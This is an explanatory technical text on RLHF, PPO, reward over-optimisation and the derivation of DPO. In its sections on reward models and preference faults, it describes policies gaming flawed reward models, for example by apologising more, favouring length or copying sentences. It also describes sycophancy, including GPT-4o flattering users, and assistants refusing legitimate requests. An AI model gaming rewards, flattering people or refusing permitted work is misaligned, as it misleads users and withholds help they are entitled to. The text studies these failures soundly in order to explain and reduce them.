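Developers now have a score for any response and could train the policy simply to maximise it. In practice they also penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model, the frozen copy of the SFT model. The objective for a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

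The first term is the average reward when prompts come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy writes the responses. The second is the average KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a constant, beta. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

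To estimate it, a program samples responses from the policy, looks up the log-probability that each model gives them, and averages the differences.

To compare three policies in the three-answer example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and beta is 1.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
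| Stay at the reference | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Move part of the way | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Always answer B | 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.204 | −0.20 |

Always answering B earns the highest reward, but its penalty of $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.204, makes this policy worse than no training. The best policy lies between the reference and always answering B, and its exact formula is the starting point for DPO. How far it moves from the reference depends on beta. At a beta of 0.1, always answering B would score 0.88 and the compromise only 0.39.

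The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. The SFT loss averages over human answers, so it rises when the model gives low probability to anything people write. The KL divergence here averages over the policy's own answers, so it rises when the policy writes things that the reference model rarely writes. The policy can drop many of the reference model's answers with only a fairly small increase in the divergence. Always answering B gives a divergence of 1.204, even though the policy abandons two answers that together had a 70% chance under the reference model. If the reference model had given B a probability of only 0.001, the same policy would have a divergence of 6.9.

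The penalty keeps the policy varied and close to text that the reward model can judge. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, which was part of the task, because they asked labellers only about style. They found that two runs with the same beta could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and automatically raised beta when the policy was too far away and lowered it when the policy was too close.

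### Why sampling blocks ordinary gradients

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed text, so the loss depends on the model's parameters only through the probabilities the model assigns to known tokens. These probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can compute how to adjust each parameter. In the RLHF objective, the reward model scores text that the policy generates.

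Suppose the policy gives the word "because" a probability of 0.300 and the program samples it. A small change to a parameter raises that probability to 0.301. With the same random number, the program almost certainly samples "because" again, and the reward model gives the same text the same score. The score appears not to depend on the parameter, even though the change made this response more likely. Backpropagation can't pass through the sampling step either, because tokens are discrete and the sampled token can't change by a small amount.

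With three possible answers we could avoid sampling by adding up reward times probability over all of them. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1410}$ possible responses of 300 tokens. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, instead rewrite the gradient as an average that can be estimated from samples. Writing $R(y)$ for the reward after the penalty,

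$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The last step uses the fact that the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by its value. The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the resulting extra term averages to zero. No derivative of the reward model appears in the result, so the reward could also come from a person or a unit test. Each sampled response contributes the same gradient as an SFT example, multiplied by the response's reward, so a positive reward makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

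These estimates are noisy because they use only a few of the possible responses. Subtracting a baseline, usually the expected reward, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. At the start of training in the three-answer example, the policy equals the reference model, so there is no penalty, and the expected reward is 0.1. The advantages of A, B and C are −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1. Sampling B raises B's probability, and sampling A slightly lowers A's, because A's reward is slightly below the policy's average.

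### One iteration of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, for games and simulated robots. When PPO is used on a language model, the current policy starts each iteration by generating complete responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model takes each prompt with its response and outputs one score, which the program assigns to the response's final token.

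The program then runs the reference model over the same text and subtracts the KL penalty token by token. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, the penalty is beta times 0.69. If the policy gave the token a lower probability than the reference model did, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus. The penalties add up to beta times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response.

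A response of 300 tokens now has one score at the end and a small penalty at each token, which says little about which tokens made the answer good. The value network estimates this. It reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. If $R_t$ is the reward at that token after the penalty, the basic estimate of how much the token helped is

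$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For the beginner who asked why a Python loop skips items, the value network might predict 0.2 just before the token that names the correct cause and 0.7 just after it. That token gets credit of 0.5, minus its penalty. If the response later recommends a fix that doesn't work and the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the token that caused the drop gets −0.3. PPO's usual advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ combines these differences over the current and later tokens, giving less weight to tokens further ahead.

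The final step updates the policy. Sampling text is slow, so it makes sense to take several gradient steps on each batch, and Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over theirs. But the advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues note that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often lead to destructively large updates. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it, and maximises the average of

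$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a range around 1, and Schulman and colleagues suggest an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat after that, so this token contributes no gradient beyond that point. If its advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. When an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it. Updates for other tokens can push this token's probability past either boundary, so the clip isn't a hard limit.

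At the same time, the value network learns to predict the rewards the batch received. Then the program discards the batch, and the updated policy generates new responses.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO's clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. The policies were tiny networks controlling simulated joints, so the results show why PPO became a standard algorithm but not that it is the best choice for language models.

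The clip limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that generated the current batch. Many small updates could still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits the policy's total drift from the SFT model it started as, which stays fixed throughout training.

PPO-style RLHF involves four networks:

| Network | During PPO | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | Writes the responses; becomes the final assistant |
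| Reference model | Frozen | Gives the probabilities needed for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Frozen | Scores each complete response |
| Value network | Trained | Predicts the reward still to come at each token |

Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value network the same size. They initialized the value network with the reward model's parameters and kept it separate from the policy, because sharing parameters could damage the policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved compute and the largest reward models were sometimes unstable to train. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that in current reasoning models PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO, a later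 algorithm, has no value network. After training, developers need only the policy.

### What the reward model makes possible

A preference pair compares two particular responses. A reward model trained on many such pairs can generalise from them to score new responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. This is why InstructGPT's last stage needed no new human labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a language model on 2 million sampled continuations.

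As the policy improves, it writes answers that are better than those in the original pairs or that contain new kinds of mistakes, and the reward model can score these too. To see how many labels the reward model needs, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human with a program that judged whether text was positive. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices produced a policy almost as good as one trained directly on the program's scores.

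Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to keep.

However, the policy is trained to get high scores, whatever produces them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against it can gain reward by apologising more. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary and also made it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. According to Lambert, common symptoms in trained assistants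 include wordiness, telling users what they want to hear, and refusing legitimate requests, such as how to kill a Linux process.

### Reward over-optimisation

Training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and some of the highest scores are likely to be mistakes. Small errors in the reward model might do little harm if training changed the policy only slightly, but further training can lead to reward over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

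Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved, then got worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

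Measuring this curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and tested smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold model's score throughout.

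The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found formulas that fit the gold score, measured relative to its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly the score improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to its starting value where $\log d = a/b$. The policy has therefore lost everything it gained once $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula by fitting it to results for up to 1,000 samples,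 and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the peak was higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors in the proxy can partly explain why true quality falls short of the proxy's score, but not why quality eventually declines. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, only 1 point better than average, because high-scoring answers tend to have positive noise. But a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text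 unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would, so the researchers left it out of their main experiments. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives more reason to keep the penalty. It compares ordinary RLHF with a version that has no reference model, using three sizes of the open Pythia models. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the policy moved away quickly at first and then levelled off. Without a reference model, it kept drifting, and a distance that was harmless for two of the sizes came with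 severe over-optimisation for the third. The two results are compatible, because even if a penalty doesn't make a policy better at a given distance, stopping at a sensible distance is still valuable, especially when there is no gold model to show where the gold score peaks.

The gold model makes these experiments possible, but it is also their main weakness, because its scores are correct by definition, while human labellers can make mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labellers liked the results. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A reward model that perfectly predicted those labellers' preferences would also favour copied text.

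### Newer evidence on over-optimisation

One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found that it made no difference on their style tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final score, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two.

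*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds of PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and the gold scores improved. For most versions the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large assistants.

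Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. They proved, for a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution, that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Best-of-n sampling shows where the square root comes from. The best of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean for large $n$, and picking it costs a KL divergence of about $\log n$. Beyond a $K$ of about $\log M$, the data can't support any further improvement, and more optimisation only exploits the reward model's errors.

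They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows very slowly, rising by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in comparisons. The exact formula remains uncertain, since plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the result still needs testing with PPO.

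A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with a gold model more often at every size. But when the judges chose between fresh responses during training, the verdict-only judges led to better peak policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. These policies were trained with an online form of DPO instead of PPO, so over-optimisation isn't specific to PPO. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. Still,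 accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure how well a judge handles the new text that the policy keeps producing during training.

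## What problem was DPO designed to solve?

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to achieve the goal of RLHF with a simpler procedure. DPO keeps RLHF's objective, including the KL penalty, as well as the preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces the two steps of fitting a reward model and running PPO against it with a single step, minimising a classification loss on the pairs. In that loss, the policy's own probabilities take the place of reward scores.

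In theory, both procedures lead to the same policy if the model can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that real networks don't meet this condition, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues also didn't offer DPO as a fix for reward over-optimisation. They left open how that problem would appear in DPO, and wondered whether a slight decline in one of their training runs was an example of it.

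### What the standard procedure costs

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model, usually a network with billions of parameters, before they train the policy. If they change the preference data, they have to retrain the reward model and then the policy.

PPO also generates text throughout training, which is slow. A model can process an existing 300-token response in one pass, but it needs 300 consecutive passes to write one of that length. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, timed PPO on Llama 7B, a base model from Meta. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, because full PPO required too many resources. Each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which inference, including writing the response, took 17.23 and updating the weights took 1.52.

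PPO also needs much more memory than SFT. A network in training takes up much more memory than a frozen one because the program also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists memory requirements of 126 GB for SFT and 280 GB for PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO trains two networks and keeps two frozen, so these figures fit a tally of 126 GB for each network in training and 14 GB for each frozen one. By the same tally, DPO would need 140 GB, because it trains one network and keeps one frozen. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on a model of this size needs 220 GB, more than three times as much as SFT. The two PPO estimates differ in what they count, but both are far above the 80 GB available on each GPU that Santacroce and colleagues used.

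Finally, PPO has many settings that can ruin a training run. Gopalan and colleagues list beta, the clip range and the learning rate among the sensitive ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO is unstable partly because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, so the reward model may give higher scores on one prompt than on another even when the responses are no better. PPO needs a baseline to correct for this, and the value network that supplies it can be hard to train. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so any offset the two share cancels.

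| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages after SFT | Reward model, then policy | Policy |
| Networks needed while the policy trains | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | Policy, reference model |
| Networks updated in that stage | Policy and value network | Policy |
| Text generated during training | A new response to each prompt in every batch | None |
| Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, by the tally above | 280 GB | 140 GB |

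DPO still needs responses for its preference pairs, but developers can generate them once, before training, or often reuse a public dataset. However, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a fixed set of responses may limit what the policy can explore.

Because the responses are fixed, DPO also doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory during training. The reference model can be run over every pair beforehand, and its log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses stored. PPO can't do this, because its policy keeps generating new responses. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that storing these numbers cuts peak memory by about 50%. The reduction must depend on the set-up, since the reference model accounts for only 14 of the 140 GB in the tally above. It would be closer to half where the model's weights take up most of the memory, as they can with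 LoRA.

Researchers can also reduce PPO's memory use and running time without replacing it. Santacroce and colleagues used one base model for all four roles by switching different sets of LoRA weights on and off. This freed enough memory to process four samples at once, and the time per sample fell to 6.47 seconds, three quarters of which was still spent on inference.

### Open models in early 2023

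When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, OpenAI had been publishing results from RLHF on language models for almost four years. Few groups outside the large companies could make RLHF work. Lambert recalls that many were struggling to build open versions of the pipeline, and that most models described as "aligned" had only been trained with SFT.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give three reasons why RLHF with PPO is hard to reproduce. Small details of the code can decide whether training is stable, open-ended answers are hard to evaluate, and each experiment takes a long time. They went back to the easier task of summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details that mattered. They were the first to openly reproduce how Stiennon and colleagues' results improved with model size, more than three years after the original work.

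One of these details concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a slightly different probability each time the program computes it, so PPO's ratio between the updated policy and the old one differs from 1 before any update. Another concerns padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a fixed length. Many programs pad with the end-of-text token, and because the training code ignores padding, the model never learns to stop writing. Neither mistake necessarily produces an error message, so a group might see only that its model is poor and not know why.

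Rafailov and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. For their dialogue experiment, they tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, but they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base model Pythia-2.8B. The PPO model may even have been the larger of the two, since the file they link to has "6B" in its name. One bad model is weak evidence against PPO, but it shows what was publicly available at the time. Without a working PPO model for dialogue, the researchers used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute.

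According to Lambert, people took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought many more groups into the field.

### Was PPO at fault, or its tuning?

The clearest evidence comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained CodeLlama-34B, a coding model from Meta, on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They started with a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64, then added three changes one after another. The APPS columns below give the share of problems for which at least one of five programs was correct. The last column gives the average score from a reward model not used in training, in a separate dialogue experiment with a smaller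 model.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. Adding advantage normalisation closed nearly all of that gap. This method rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard average and spread, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards. Using larger batches as well made PPO better than the SFT model. Larger batches probably help because few programs pass every test on the harder problems, so a batch of 64 may contain hardly any successes.

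The last change makes the reference model slowly follow the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks. Letting the reference model move changes the objective itself, because the penalty no longer measures the policy's distance from the SFT model.

The rewards in the coding experiment came from tests, so a faulty reward model can't explain the drop. The problem was in the optimisation, and standard techniques from other areas of reinforcement learning mostly fixed it, so in that sense the tuning was at fault. Huang and colleagues' results support this. Once they had the details right, they used one learning rate for all stages and model sizes, without searching for the best value, and still got large improvements, although some runs failed.

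But PPO's need for so much care is itself a weakness. The same algorithm ended about 21 points below its starting point or 6 points above it, depending on choices that a newcomer could easily get wrong. Basic PPO did well on dialogue but not on every task, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another. A large laboratory can run PPO many times until it works, but a university group with a few GPUs may get only a handful of attempts. DPO was most useful to these smaller groups.

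### Earlier ways around reinforcement learning

Several methods already avoided reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling needs only a reward model, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer, and in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment the gains levelled off only at about 128 samples. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Google's SLiC-HF trains the model until the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a set margin, with an extra term to keep the model close to the SFT model. RRHF trains the model to give higher probabilities to higher-scoring responses to the same prompt, and to imitate the best one.

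These methods were simple but did not always work well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a loss that pushed the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses apart, without giving more weight to pairs the model ranked wrongly, could make the model produce degenerate text. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, RRHF scored 0.523, slightly below the SFT model. DPO's advantage over the other training losses is that it is derived from the RLHF objective, so beta has the same meaning in both.

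### Faults in the preferences themselves

Like RLHF, DPO takes the preference labels as given. If labellers prefer the wrong answers, DPO will still teach the model those preferences, through a simpler procedure and with less computation.

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets. Its average score across their benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 after SFT alone, so some datasets made the model worse overall. One of these came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from different models. Training on its 2023 votes reduced the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that safety fell with both methods because the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

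Conservative DPO, a variant Lambert describes, handles random labelling mistakes by assuming that a certain share of the labels are reversed. Systematic bias is harder to handle because it looks just like a real preference. If labellers choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.41 higher, and both RLHF and DPO will make flattery more common.

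Something similar happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

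The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. User approval was a poor safeguard because a model that flatters people is likely to get good ratings from them both in training and in a trial.

Judging by its account, OpenAI did not use DPO for this update, so applying the lesson to DPO is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a developer turned the same ratings into preference pairs, flattering answers would often be the chosen ones, and DPO would raise their probability relative to the rejected answers. To correct the bias, a developer first has to notice it. They can then reduce the weight on user ratings if they train with several reward signals, or, with DPO, remove some of the pairs or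 add others that favour honest disagreement.

Even honest labels would not settle whose preferences a model should follow. RLHF and DPO usually train one policy on everyone's choices, even when groups of people want different things. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to refine its training techniques, but also to let users choose between several default personalities and to look for more democratic ways of gathering feedback on how the model should behave.

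## How does DPO turn the RLHF objective into a classification loss?

DPO's loss comes from the objective that PPO maximises, which is the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss in four steps. They solve the objective for its best policy, rewrite the reward in terms of that policy, substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model, and take the negative log-likelihood of the preference labels as the loss. We can check every step on the three-answer example.

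### The best policy

Take one prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. Such a policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, so solving the problem for one prompt solves it for all of them. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

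Moving a factor of $-\beta$ outside the sum flips both signs and divides the reward by beta:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The number $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside one. The two terms therefore merge:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

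The sum would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response and the policy's probabilities add up to one, it comes out of the sum as a constant:

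$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The policy affects only the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective's highest possible value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. This optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

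In the three-answer example, beta is 1 and the calculation goes like this:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Exponential of reward over beta | 1 | 2.718 | 0.368 | |
| Reference probability times exponential | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.074 | 1.389 |
| Best policy | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1 |

The best policy has an average reward of 0.534 and a KL divergence of 0.205 from the reference, so its objective value is 0.329, which is the logarithm of 1.389. The compromise policy in the earlier table scored slightly less, 0.30. A response gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta \log Z(x)$, here 0.329. Answer A has a reward of 0, so it becomes less likely even though it usually beats C.

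The formula is hard to use directly with a real model because $Z(x)$ sums over all possible responses. There are about $10^{1410}$ possible responses of 300 tokens, so the sum can't be computed exactly, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work for the formula. Their contribution was to rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

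### From the policy back to the reward

If a reward function determines its best policy, then the best policy should tell us something about the reward. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ turns its product into a sum:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

Moving the reward to one side and multiplying by beta gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

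The first term is the implicit reward, $\hat{r}(x,y)$. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. Each is 0.329 below the true reward, so B's implicit reward is still exactly 1 higher than A's, and A's is 1 higher than C's.

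The second term still contains the sum that nobody can compute, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt.

### From the reward to the loss

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we substitute the expression above for both responses, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the implicit rewards remain:

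$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big).$$

The cancellation works only if both responses answer the same prompt. For B and A, the formula gives $\sigma(0.671 + 0.329)$, or 0.73, the same probability that the true rewards give.

This equation links the labels directly to the best policy, so we can fit a policy to labels in the same way as a reward model. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labellers' choices:

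$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of the policy being trained, $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The formula is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as binary logistic prediction. The input is a prompt with two responses, the label records which response was preferred, and the model predicts the probability of that label. The loss uses only fixed text, so ordinary backpropagation works. It also has no separate KL term, because the reference model's probabilities already appear in the implicit reward.

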